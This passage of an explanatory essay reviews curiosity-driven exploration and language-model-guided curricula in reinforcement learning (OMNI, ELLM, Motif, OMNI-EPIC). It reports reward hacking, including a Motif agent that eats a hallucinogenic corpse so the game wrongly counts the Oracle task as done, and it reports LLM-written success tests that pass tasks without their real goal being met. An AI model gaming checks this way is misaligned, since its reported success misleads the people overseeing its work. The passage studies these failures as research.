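Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to fix this by changing what the model predicts. They give the example of leaves moving in the wind, which are almost impossible to predict and make no difference to the agent. Their method trains a network to work out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. The network has no reason to represent the leaves, because the leaves reveal nothing about the action. A second network then predicts the first network's features, and the agent receives a reward for errors in that prediction:

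reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The constant η sets the scale. The learned features should exclude noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but they don't exclude noise that the agent can cause. Burda and colleagues put a television in a three-dimensional maze and let the agent control it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites this experiment as evidence that the learned features remain vulnerable to such noise. The network probably has to represent the picture because a sudden change in it shows that the agent pressed the remote control.

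*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) scores novelty without predicting what happens next. The method passes each observation through a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to predict the output. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second network's target is not random. The prediction error, which serves as the novelty bonus, falls as the agent sees more observations of the same kind. With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore, without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

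Fresh static can still supply observations that the predictor hasn't learned. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several curiosity methods in a maze with a noisy television. Only one beat an agent with no curiosity reward, scoring 0.9 against 0.85. It combined random network distillation with a memory of past surprises, so the agent earned reward for new kinds of surprise. Random network distillation without the memory did not beat that agent's score of 0.85.

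### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error, a change that deals with the noisy television more directly. He later developed this idea into compression progress. A model that gives an observation probability p needs −log₂ p bits to record it, so better predictions make for shorter records:

compression progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

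If learning raises an observation's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the number of bits needed to record it falls from 3 to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 2. A light that always flashes as expected takes 0 bits before and after learning, and a random black or white pixel takes 1 bit both times, so the formula rewards neither the fully familiar nor the purely random. Choosing tasks by learning progress applies the same idea to success rates.

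Improvement is hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible method was known. A simple shortcut, measuring how much the model's error on an observation falls after training on it, can reward noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, the result is 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent earns a small reward, and it could keep earning such rewards forever even though the model gets no better at predicting the next toss.

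Bhaskara and Wang address this by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has finished learning:

reward = current error − critic's estimate of the remaining error

With an accurate critic, the random pixel scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the unfamiliar door scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The critic can become accurate before the world model does, because judging how hard something is to predict is usually easier than predicting it. Bhaskara and Wang tested their method in a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events. The method trained the world model faster and to higher accuracy than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation did.

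The grid world was deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence about richer ones. The critic also can't distinguish noise from patterns that the world model is too small to learn, and the reward vanishes in both cases. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an efficient use of a limited model. For an open-ended system, this is a drawback because the agent may never explore something that a larger model could have learned.

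Even a perfect measure of compression progress would reward some trivial learning. For example, an agent might explore an endless city where each street has its own simple rule for numbering houses. Every rule the agent learns shortens its record of the city, so the rewards never stop, even though few people would care about the hundredth rule.

### Where formulas still do well

Formulas do better when the designer has already settled what is worth learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested several in tasks of this kind. They used a model capable of in-context learning, meaning that it improves its predictions from examples in its input without any change to its weights. This makes it cheap to check how much an observation helped. The researchers hide the observation from the model's input and see how much worse it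 predicts what comes later:

reward = Σ over later observations [log-probability with the observation − log-probability without it]

This avoids the problem with the coin toss, because knowing the result of one fair toss doesn't help predict another.

One test used Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns how many pegs are right. With reliable feedback, an agent rewarded only for surprise, a form of prediction error, did about as well as one trained directly to find the code. Elmoznino and colleagues then secretly chose one colour per game and made the feedback unreliable for any guess that used it. The surprise-seeking agent did worse than one that guessed at random. Agents trained on compression progress or on the new reward still did well.

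Both results follow from a formula that Elmoznino and colleagues prove:

expected surprise = expected information gained about the world + average noise

Seeking surprise is the same as seeking information unless observations are noisy, in which case the agent can raise its reward by seeking out the noise. In one test, a surprise-seeking agent sampled an unknown surface on which some patches gave noisy readings. Its reward rose during training while its data became less useful for predicting the surface, a clear case of Goodhart's law.

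The new reward's guarantee covers only tasks in which each trial's result doesn't depend on the state left by earlier trials, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments. A robot walking through a building doesn't meet this condition. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in worlds with both chance and this kind of dependence, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can always match the information gained. Their tests also don't address the problem of trivial knowledge, because in Mastermind any information about the hidden code is useful.

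### People as direct judges

Picbreeder needed no formula for interest because its visitors chose the pictures. They bred the skull image that Woolley and Stanley's goal-directed search never found. Visitors could respond to a promising shape without first listing the dimensions that made it promising.

Every choice takes a person's time. Novelty search used about 35,000 evaluations on average when it solved the hard maze. A person who spent five seconds judging each one would need about 49 hours for a single run of a small test problem. Picbreeder could show visitors a batch of pictures at once, but judging a robot's behaviour may mean watching each attempt for minutes. The judgements also go out of date as the agent learns, so people would have to rejudge the same tasks throughout training.

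## Asking a language model which tasks are interesting

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to judge what is interesting, as visitors did in Picbreeder. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model can replace human judges because it has already learned from human writing what people find interesting. The method still uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn, then asks the model which of them are worth learning.

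### The prompt

The program sends the model a text prompt with instructions, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and a list of tasks to judge. The model answers True (interesting) or False (boring) for each task on the second list. The prompt can also describe the environment. For BabyAI, it lists the colours and types of object and explains how the tasks are worded. For Crafter, it tells the model little more than that it is a player in a game who wants to learn as many different skills as possible.

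The Crafter prompt, written for OpenAI's GPT-3, also contains three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as boring and every other task, such as making a stone sword, as interesting. The other two follow the same pattern with iron pickaxes and with placing stone. The examples show GPT-3 that repeating a mastered task in larger numbers is boring, which is the distinction the main Crafter experiment tests.

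The BabyAI prompt, written for the later GPT-4, roughly defines interesting tasks as novel, diverse, worth learning and sufficiently different from what the agent can already do. In its examples, sequences that only recombine mastered instructions are boring. If the agent can go to an object and open a door, for instance, then going to an object and then opening a door is boring, but picking something up is interesting. GPT-4 also has to write out its reasoning before judging the tasks.

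OMNI doesn't ask for all the verdicts at once. After each round of tests, it sorts the tasks as follows:

1. Take the unsorted task with the highest success rate and put it on the interesting list.
2. Show the model the interesting list as tasks the agent does well, and ask which of the remaining tasks are boring.
3. Move those tasks to the boring list.
4. Repeat until every task is on one of the lists.

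In Crafter, collecting wood might be the first task on the interesting list. The model then rejects collecting two to ten pieces, and the easiest remaining task, perhaps placing a table, goes on the list next. If the model hadn't rejected it, collecting two pieces might have come next instead. A task therefore counts as interesting if the model never rejects it as too similar to an easier one. In practice, the model mostly judges whether tasks are redundant, which is narrower than judging whether people would find them interesting.

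### What a verdict does to practice

OMNI multiplies each task's learning-progress weight by 1 if the task is interesting and by 0.001 if it is boring. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

share of practice for task i = (weightᵢ × mᵢ) / (sum of weight × m over all tasks), with m = 1 or 0.001

Suppose ten tasks have equal learning progress. Two are interesting: making a wood pickaxe and placing a table. The other eight are collecting two, three and so on up to nine pieces of wood. With learning progress alone, the two interesting tasks get 2/10, or 20%, of the practice. If the model judges all ten correctly, they get 2/(2 + 8 × 0.001), or about 99.6%. Wrong verdicts change the shares as follows:

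| Verdicts | Pickaxe | Table | Eight wood tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning progress alone) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| All correct | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| One wood task called interesting | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| Pickaxe called boring | 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.8% |

Wrongly accepting a wood task slows the agent down by wasting a third of its practice. Wrongly rejecting the pickaxe task is worse. In 100,000 attempts, the agent would practise making a pickaxe about 99 times, compared with 10,000 times without the language model. Much of the game depends on the pickaxe, so the agent could also fail to learn later tasks.

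Even rapid learning progress is unlikely to offset the factor of 1,000 from such a mistake, because the S-shaped curve that sets the weights limits how far one task can get ahead of another. GPT-3's answer can change later, since OMNI queries it again as the agent's success rates change. However, Zhang and colleagues store GPT-3's answers and reuse them across training runs to save money, so a repeated question always gets the same answer, right or wrong. Repeated runs therefore understate how much the results would vary if OMNI queried GPT-3 afresh each time.

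### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter has 22 tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed hunger and enemies from the game, kept the 15 tasks unrelated to survival and counted them as interesting. In the 90 numerical repeats, which they counted as boring, the agent had to collect two to ten units of one of six resources, or place or make two to five of one of nine objects. The agent always failed the rest of the 1,128 tasks. BabyAI's tasks are sequences of one to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door.

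Each method had ten training runs of 100 million steps, each with a different random seed. A run took about 33 hours in Crafter and 60 in BabyAI on one graphics processor. The table gives the median number of tasks learned, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A task again counts as learned when its success rate reaches 20%.

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
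| Crafter, all 1,128 tasks | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| BabyAI, all 1,364 tasks | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |

In both environments, OMNI's lead over learning progress was statistically significant at each of four points during training. In Crafter, the average success rate on the 15 interesting tasks rose from 52% to 78%.

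OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. Roughly 68 of the 82 tasks it learned were numerical repeats, compared with about 46 repeats for learning progress alone. This is probably because Crafter's harder tasks require repeating the easier ones. An agent that learns to make tools has to gather more than one piece of wood, so it learns some of the repeats without practising them separately.

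The BabyAI gain is much smaller in absolute terms. The number of tasks learned doubled from 4 to 8 out of 1,364, but the agent still failed nearly everything, with an average success rate of 0.75%, up from 0.59%. Zhang and colleagues point out that BabyAI agents that learn harder tasks usually learn from expert demonstrations, which OMNI doesn't use. With this much training, most of the longer sequences were too hard to learn under any curriculum.

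Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on the original version of Crafter, in which the agent has to eat and fight. OMNI again did best, but they ran each method only three times and for less than a third as long. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second by chance one time in 20, so this result adds little evidence that OMNI is better.

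### A hand-written judge for comparison

To measure how much GPT-3's mistakes reduced OMNI's performance, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with an oracle, a hand-written list of correct verdicts. In Crafter the list gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks, and in BabyAI to tasks with a single instruction. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both environments, and only one of the differences they tested was statistically significant. With ten runs per method, they could have missed a modest gap, but a large one is unlikely.

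However, the oracle's list records the researchers' opinion. They decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, wrote prompt examples that fit this decision, and then found that the model's choices worked about as well as theirs. They didn't ask players or anyone else which tasks they found worth learning. The near tie shows that GPT-3 could apply a sensible distinction to tasks that weren't among its examples, and the gain over learning progress shows that removing redundant tasks helps an agent learn. Neither result shows that a language model shares people's interests in general.

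Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge, a sentence-embedding model, which converts each task description into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. They grouped tasks with similar descriptions, and once one task in a group was on the interesting list, they treated the rest as boring. In a shorter version of the main Crafter test, this judge did as well as GPT-3. It was enough to recognise that "collect wood" and "collect 5 wood" are nearly the same sentence, so the main result doesn't depend on a deeper grasp of what matters to people.

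### When similar wording is not enough

Two further sets of Crafter tasks were harder to judge. In one, Zhang and colleagues added all 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and counted the pairs as boring. In the other, they replaced each verb with five synonyms, so "collect wood" also appeared as, for example, "gather wood" and "harvest wood". The reworded tasks had the same test of success as the originals. All of these experiments used ten runs per method and 30 million steps. The table again gives the median number of tasks learned.

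| | With pairs (1,233 tasks) | With synonyms (1,653 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 6 (3–6) | 80 (77–82) |
| Learning progress | 67 (65–69) | 302 (287–306) |
| OMNI | 96 (93–99) | 307 (296–318) |
| Oracle | 101 (97–105) | 389 (380–393) |
| OMNI with corrected prompt | not needed | 393 (376–397) |

With pairs of tasks, OMNI clearly beat learning progress and came close to the oracle, although the oracle was significantly better on some measures. The sentence-embedding judge did worse than GPT-3 this time. Zhang and colleagues explain that "collect wood and stone" is a longer sentence than "collect wood", so it can look more novel than "collect coal". An agent that can already collect wood and stone separately has little to learn from collecting both, while coal is new to it. Judging this requires considering what the agent can do as well as how the task is worded, so this result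 is better evidence for using a language model than the main experiment.

GPT-3 misjudged synonymous tasks, which hindered the agent's learning. For example, it rejected "gather wood" once the agent could collect wood. That is reasonable for anyone who reads English, but the agent received each task as a set of unfamiliar words and had to learn from scratch that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. OMNI therefore withheld practice the agent needed, and the agent learned 82 fewer tasks than with the oracle. On the full set, OMNI was barely better than learning progress, though its agent still learned more of the tasks the researchers considered interesting.

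Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by telling GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language and saw synonyms as completely different tasks. OMNI then matched the oracle. The fix was easy, but they had found the problem by comparing OMNI with the oracle. In an environment where nobody could write the oracle's list, the missing practice might go unnoticed. The researchers also showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks. Both models produced a plausible analysis and changed their verdicts without being told what was wrong. These were preliminary trials of the models' answers, and no agent was trained on the results.

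*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared human and model ratings of mathematics problems and found that the models' ratings reflect some human judgements but generally not how much people differ from one another. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning, describes foundation models as promising for choosing tasks, but describes how to measure interest and difficulty in general as an open question.

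OMNI's fixed lists also kept the system from inventing tasks that GPT-3 would wrongly judge interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to show flaws once a system optimises against it, in line with Goodhart's law, and propose correcting it with human feedback. They also tried OMNI in the AI2-THOR kitchen, where GPT-4 wrote the tasks. Other researchers have rewarded agents directly for doing what a language model suggests or prefers, which puts the model under more optimisation pressure.

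### Goals suggested by a language model

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest goals as the agent played. Their method, ELLM, starts with a text description of what the agent can see, along with a list of verbs the agent can use. In Crafter, OpenAI's Codex model reads this and answers the question of what to do next. If the agent then does something similar to a suggestion, it gets a reward:

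reward = similarity between the suggested goal and a description of what the agent did, if above a threshold; otherwise 0

A second language model measures the similarity by comparing sentence embeddings. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode (one play-through of the game). Du and colleagues found this limit essential because without it the agent can keep collecting rewards for the same easy goal.

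The ELLM experiments used a version of Crafter made harder to explore by letting the agent attempt nonsensical actions such as eating a zombie. The agent received no reward from the game itself. Over five runs, ELLM came to unlock about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than 3 for random network distillation and other methods that reward novelty. An agent rewarded only for goals from the game's own list that were sensible in its current situation unlocked about 9. Common sense about games helped here because most of the new things an agent could try were pointless.

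Only about 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% didn't fit the agent's situation, 16% violated common sense, and 5% were impossible in Crafter, such as building a house. Suggestions that violated common sense made up 32% of the goals for which the agent earned a reward. Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. ELLM gives no reward for a goal the model never mentions, whereas OMNI still gives the agent a little practice on rejected tasks.

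ELLM's results also depended on how accurate the language model was. In Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies misplaced objects, the model classified each possible place for an object as right or wrong. It correctly classified at least 87% of the wrong places in all four rooms, and between 50% and 88% of the right ones. ELLM did much better than other exploration methods in the two rooms where the model was most accurate on the right places. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on a living-room table, which suggests that the benchmark's answers reflected taste.

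ELLM can also keep rewarding a skill that the agent mastered long ago, because its prompt describes the present scene rather than the agent's long-term record, and it filters out only goals achieved earlier in the same episode. OMNI's prompt includes the agent's existing skills, so the judge can select other ones.

### Preferences turned into a reward

A language model can also judge events after they happen. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that displays short text messages such as "The door opens." They gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked it which it preferred, or whether it had no preference. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r that matched these answers. The scores determine the probability of preferring message a to message b:

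P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

For example, Llama 2 should choose a message with a score of 2 over one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The agent receives a message's score as a reward whenever that message appears, so Llama 2 doesn't have to run while the agent plays. Scores below a threshold count as zero, and the reward shrinks each time the same message appears in an episode, since otherwise the agent could repeat one high-scoring event indefinitely. ELLM prevents this repetition by limiting the agent to one reward per goal. Both methods therefore need a hand-written rule against repetition, even though they use a language model to judge what is worthwhile.

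An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained directly on the game score. It killed more monsters and survived longer, while the agent trained on the score rushed down into more dangerous levels. Motif did depend on some earlier training on the score, because the messages that Llama 2 compared came from agents trained to maximise it. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the game's reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded. Larger versions of Llama 2 led to higher success rates.

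Llama 2's judgments differed slightly in kind from those of OMNI's models, because the standard prompt included hints about good play, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif worked well without these hints, but better with them. They could also steer the agent by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking for a preference for gold raised the amount collected by 106%, and asking for combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150%. This is convenient for designers, but it means that the agent is learning from judgments that can change considerably with the prompt.

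On a task that required finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, an agent trained on Motif's reward and the game's reward combined succeeded about 30% of the time, though it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster appeared to be the Oracle, and the game counted the task as complete. An agent trained on the game's reward alone didn't discover this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each led to acceptable behaviour produced unwanted behaviour when combined.

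With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. In a version of the task that didn't count hallucinations as successes, Motif still performed well, but with a lower success rate. The faulty success test made cheating possible, but the different results from the two prompts show that small changes in a language model's preferences can determine whether an agent finds the flaw.

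*SENSEI* (2025) extends this approach from messages to images. It trains a reward function on a vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is more interesting. The agent first tries to reach interesting situations, then explores from there towards situations where its world model is uncertain. In two environments, it collected more reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading method that doesn't use such judgements. The judgements became less accurate when objects blocked one another from view.

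### Judging what a task leads to

Lehman and Stanley valued stepping stones for what they make possible later, but a model that judges whether a task is redundant doesn't measure this. Making a pickaxe and placing a decorative object may be equally different from everything the agent can already do, but only the pickaxe opens up more of the game. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) raises this objection to OMNI and similar methods, which judge tasks individually and don't model how practice on one task affects others.

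Their method asks a language model, before training starts, which tasks would help with which others. The answers form a network of links, each with a strength C between 0 and 1. The downstream potential D of a task m adds up its expected benefit to every other task t that the agent hasn't yet solved:

D(m) = Σ over t [importance of t × value of the strongest path from m to t]

The value of a path is the product of its links' strengths, multiplied by a discount factor κ once for each link so that distant benefits count for less. A task that helps with no other task has a potential of zero. Suppose collecting wood helps with making a pickaxe (C = 0.9), and the pickaxe helps with collecting stone (C = 0.8). Suppose also that κ is 0.9 and both later tasks have an importance of 1. The pickaxe then adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the potential of collecting wood, and stone adds 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8, or about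 0.58, for a total of about 1.39.

The system then combines this potential with learning progress, after putting importance and potential on comparable scales:

priority of m = learning progress × [importance of m + α × D(m)]

The constant α sets the weight given to the potential. In this part of the method, a task with a missed link loses only its bonus and can still be practiced because of its own importance, whereas a task that OMNI wrongly judges uninteresting gets almost no practice. Pappalardo and colleagues also use the language model to estimate whether the agent is ready for tasks at which it has never succeeded, since past learning progress can't be used to distinguish between them.

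They tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. The gains were largest when the agent had to learn one target task, including targets on which learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When the agent had to do well on all 256 goals, the gains were modest if it was limited to basic actions and larger if it could reuse learned skills. This makes sense because an agent that can reuse skills benefits more directly from having learned the right earlier task.

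The language model makes these predictions only once, before training, and the method ignores the possibility that learning one task might harm another. The method can also count only the stepping stones that the model predicts. Those may be enough in a game whose tools and materials follow a familiar pattern, but Lehman and Stanley's argument concerns stepping stones that nobody foresees. A language model may have little relevant human writing to draw on for those.

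## Generating new tasks without a fixed list

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model only chose among tasks that Zhang and colleagues had listed in advance, each with its own test of success. A system that invents tasks needs a proposer, a way to build an environment where the agent can attempt each task, and a success detector that works for any task proposed. It also can't measure learning progress on every possible task, because there are infinitely many.

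### An endless supply of kitchen tasks

AI2-THOR, the simulated kitchen, removes one of these problems because the environment already exists. The agent has 13 actions, such as moving ahead, picking up an object and slicing it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 receives a list of tasks that the agent completes more than 60% of the time and a list of tasks that the agent has tried but can't do yet. It then proposes new tasks and writes a test for each, as a sequence of states that the kitchen has to pass through. For "pick up an apple, then put it down", the agent must be holding the apple in the first state and not holding it in the second. The simulator tracks every object, so a program can check this.

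In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but it couldn't find bread or a plate, pick up the apple, or open the fridge. GPT-4 wrote that the agent should practise simple actions on objects it could already find and look for some new ones. It proposed picking up the knife, finding the coffee machine and slicing the potato with the knife. Slicing a potato seems ambitious for an agent that can't pick up an apple. The test for that task requires the agent to see the potato and then the knife, and the potato to end up sliced, but it doesn't check that the agent used the knife, as the task specifies.

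The two baselines, uniform sampling and learning progress, used random tasks. A program combined up to ten random states into a sequence and discarded impossible ones, such as a fridge in the agent's hand. GPT-4 only put the result into words. One of these tasks began with lifting an egg and breaking it, and ended with a potato in the sink and the bread in slices. Such chains are hard to complete because an agent that managed each of five steps half the time would finish the whole chain about 3% of the time.

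Over ten runs per method, OMNI's agent learned a median of 13 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 17. The learning-progress baseline learned 2, and uniform sampling learned none. OMNI and the learning-progress baseline added tasks equally often and used the same rule to choose which to practise, so the gap between them comes from how each one generated new tasks.

However, Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have scored the methods on the same tasks. They describe no common test set and evaluated each method only on tasks that had already come up in its training. The scores therefore depend on how many easy tasks each method had on its list. An agent trained on random chains may well have been able to find the coffee machine, but it would get credit only if the program had happened to generate that task. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 proposes learnable tasks far more often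 than a random generator does. It is unclear whether OMNI's agent was more capable overall. The value of asking for interesting tasks is also unclear, because no baseline proposed tasks that were easy but dull.

Voyager, another agent from 2023, also uses a language model to propose its tasks. It acts by running code that the model writes for a ready-made programming interface. Zhang and colleagues' agent learns from basic actions instead, which can take more computation but doesn't limit the agent to what an interface allows. Both systems still depend on a world that someone else built, so GPT-4 can't usefully propose a task like crossing a river to the kitchen agent.

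### Writing the environment as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment too; EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. Each task has an English description and a Python program that builds the scene, calculates the reward and tests for success. Faldor and colleagues presented the system at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

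Faldor and colleagues' long-term aim is what they call Darwin completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate. In these experiments, though, the models could only write code for PyBullet, an existing physics simulator, so the researchers don't claim to have reached that aim. Most of the experiments used a simulated robot called R2D2, which can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump or stay still. It can push objects but can't grip them.

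The system works as follows:

1. Start an archive with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.
2. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed to learn.
3. Show these to Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, and ask it for a new task that is both learnable and interesting.
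4. Have the same model write the environment code. If the code produces an error, send the error message back for repair, up to five times, and then give up on the task.
5. Show the new task to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, together with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. Discard the task if GPT-4o judges it uninteresting.
6. Train an agent on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already learned.
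7. Run the success test. If the agent passes, store the task as learned.
8. If the agent fails, revise the environment, for example by simplifying the scene or changing the reward, and train again. If the agent still fails, store the task as a failure.

To measure similarity, the system converts each task's description and code into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks, rather than very different ones, so that the proposer can use them as stepping stones. They also suspect that seeing only part of the archive may help the proposer, just as artists and scientists sometimes benefit from not knowing everything that came before.

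Because the proposer sees so little of the archive, it may reinvent a task it wasn't shown. The second check of interest in step 5 is meant to catch this, but few sensible tasks would fail it, because GPT-4o is instructed to accept a task that meets any one of five conditions: it is new, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful, or not too easy.

OMNI calculated learning progress from repeated tests, but OMNI-EPIC has Claude use an agent's record of successes and failures to estimate what the agent could learn next. This saves a lot of testing, and it makes learnability, like interest, depend on a language model's judgement. Faldor and colleagues guide this judgement with fixed rules in the prompt. They tell Claude that the robot can't pick up, carry or stack objects, and they forbid mazes and tasks that need these skills. They also ask for designs that do no harm to humans and fit human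 values.

### From one bridge to the next

The bridge tasks show how the archive helps the system build new tasks from old ones. Faldor and colleagues described the first bridge themselves, with two-metre gaps between coloured segments. Claude then proposed a bridge without gaps whose segments move. Two platforms stand 20 metres apart, and the five segments between them rise and fall in a two-second cycle, each slightly out of step with the last. Neighbouring segments can differ in height by almost 1.2 metres, so the robot has to time its crossing. Claude's description made each segment three metres long, which would have left two metres of the bridge missing, but the code divides the space evenly into segments of 3.4 metres.

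After agents had learned to cross both bridges, Claude combined them into one with six moving segments and one-metre gaps between them. The new agent started from the policy for the moving segments and learned to cross. This time the code has a small geometric error. The segments and gaps take up 23 metres, but the platforms are only 22 metres apart, so the last segment overlaps the far platform.

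The program for this bridge defines reward and success separately. At each step, the robot gains a point if it is above the level of the platforms and loses one if it isn't, and it earns more for moving quickly towards the far side. The success test checks only whether the robot is close enough horizontally to the centre of the far platform. Faldor and colleagues separate the two because checking the result is simpler than designing a reward that guides the agent through the early stages of learning. The agent also has less opportunity to exploit flaws in the test, since it doesn't train on it.

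Under the BabyAI prompt, which described recombinations of mastered instructions as boring, GPT-4 might reject a bridge that combines two mastered skills. The cases differ because the BabyAI agent could carry out its instructions one after another, while the robot has to deal with gaps and movement at once. Even so, which tasks a model accepts as interesting depends on how researchers word the prompt.

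Failures also influence later proposals. When an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with moving platforms left out the pushing. Another agent failed to cross a field of rocks and trees, and the system produced an easier version. Faldor and colleagues describe this version as having fewer obstacles, but in the published code the number falls only from ten to nine. It probably mattered more that the obstacles now stand in a regular grid with wide lanes between them and that hitting one no longer ends the attempt.

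Faldor and colleagues tested how much agents gain from earlier policies by running the system five times on 25 tasks and training other agents from scratch on the same tasks. Agents that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks (confidence interval 42.1% to 69.5%), compared with 36.8% (31.6% to 53.7%) for agents that started from scratch. The intervals overlap. Each agent trained for two million steps on its task, but those with an earlier policy also benefited from all the training behind that policy. The result shows that earlier training carries over, but not that the sequence uses computation more efficiently than longer training on each task would.

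OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, as POET did, so no single agent learns all the skills in the archive. Faldor and colleagues expect that a single agent could learn from such a set of tasks, but they lacked the computing power to try.

### Success tests written by the proposer

The success detector has to work for tasks that nobody has seen before. Faldor and colleagues first tried giving vision-language models the task description, the code and a snapshot of the robot's behaviour for every second. In 2024 these models weren't accurate enough, so the researchers had Claude write each success test as code along with the environment. Code can check a robot's position exactly, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a pile of boxes looks like an elephant. It also needs the simulator's internal state, which has no equivalent in a real kitchen.

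Having one model write the description, the reward and the test creates another difficulty, because a single misunderstanding can affect all of them. Several of the published programs contain tests that are much easier to pass than the descriptions suggest. The first three in this table come from a run with training, and the last comes from a run without it:

| What the description asks for | What the code checks | What would be enough to pass |
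|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot's distance from the zone | Driving into the zone without the cube |
| Start a chain reaction in a row of dominoes | Whether any domino is moving downwards | Tipping over one domino |
| Push a box to a wall, climb on it and jump onto the wall | Whether the robot is touching the wall | Driving into the side of the wall |
| Pick up debris, put each piece in the right bin and return | Whether the robot touched each piece, whether the piece then touched the right bin, and whether the robot is back at its start | Pushing every piece against the outside of its bin and driving back |

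Separating the reward from the test doesn't catch the mistake in the cube task, because both contain it. The reward should encourage the robot to push the cube towards the zone, but it measures how far the robot itself has moved towards the zone and adds a bonus when the robot arrives. An agent could therefore learn to go to the zone without the cube and still pass the test. The mistake isn't systematic, since the code for a similar cube task in the same run measures the right distance.

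If the success test wrongly passes a task, the error affects more than that task's entry in the archive. Claude may base its next proposal on a skill that no agent has, and the next agent may start from a policy that lacks it. If the test wrongly fails a task, the result can steer Claude away from something the agent could do. The test therefore affects the curriculum even though no agent trains on it directly.

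*Absolute Zero* largely avoids this danger because its environment supplies the answers. That works when a program can check the answers, but for a task like pushing a cube "into a zone", someone must first define what counts as being in the zone.

To see how often the tests were right, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot and the task descriptions, and asked whether the robot had completed each task. Their judgements agreed with the success detector 72.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the run that the paper shows in most detail, the detector passed 16 of the 22 tasks on which agents trained, so a person who answered "yes" to every task in that run would also have agreed with it 72.7% of the time.

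The published rate also doesn't separate false passes from false failures, though these harm the system in different ways. Some of the disagreements may be the viewers' mistakes, since a program reads exact positions while a person has to judge from a video whether a ball crossed a line.

### Runs with and without training

Training an agent took about an hour per task on two graphics processors. To see what the proposer would do over a longer period, Faldor and colleagues also ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without any training. They assumed agents could learn every task, and left out tasks whose code didn't run.

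The tasks moved far from the three starting points. Some extended the ball-kicking task with goalkeepers, moving targets or a pass from a teammate. Others involved dodging balls in an arena, clearing a building site, serving tables in a restaurant and searching a two-storey building for a missing person. Each group included variations, such as fetching an object outdoors, in connected rooms or from another floor.

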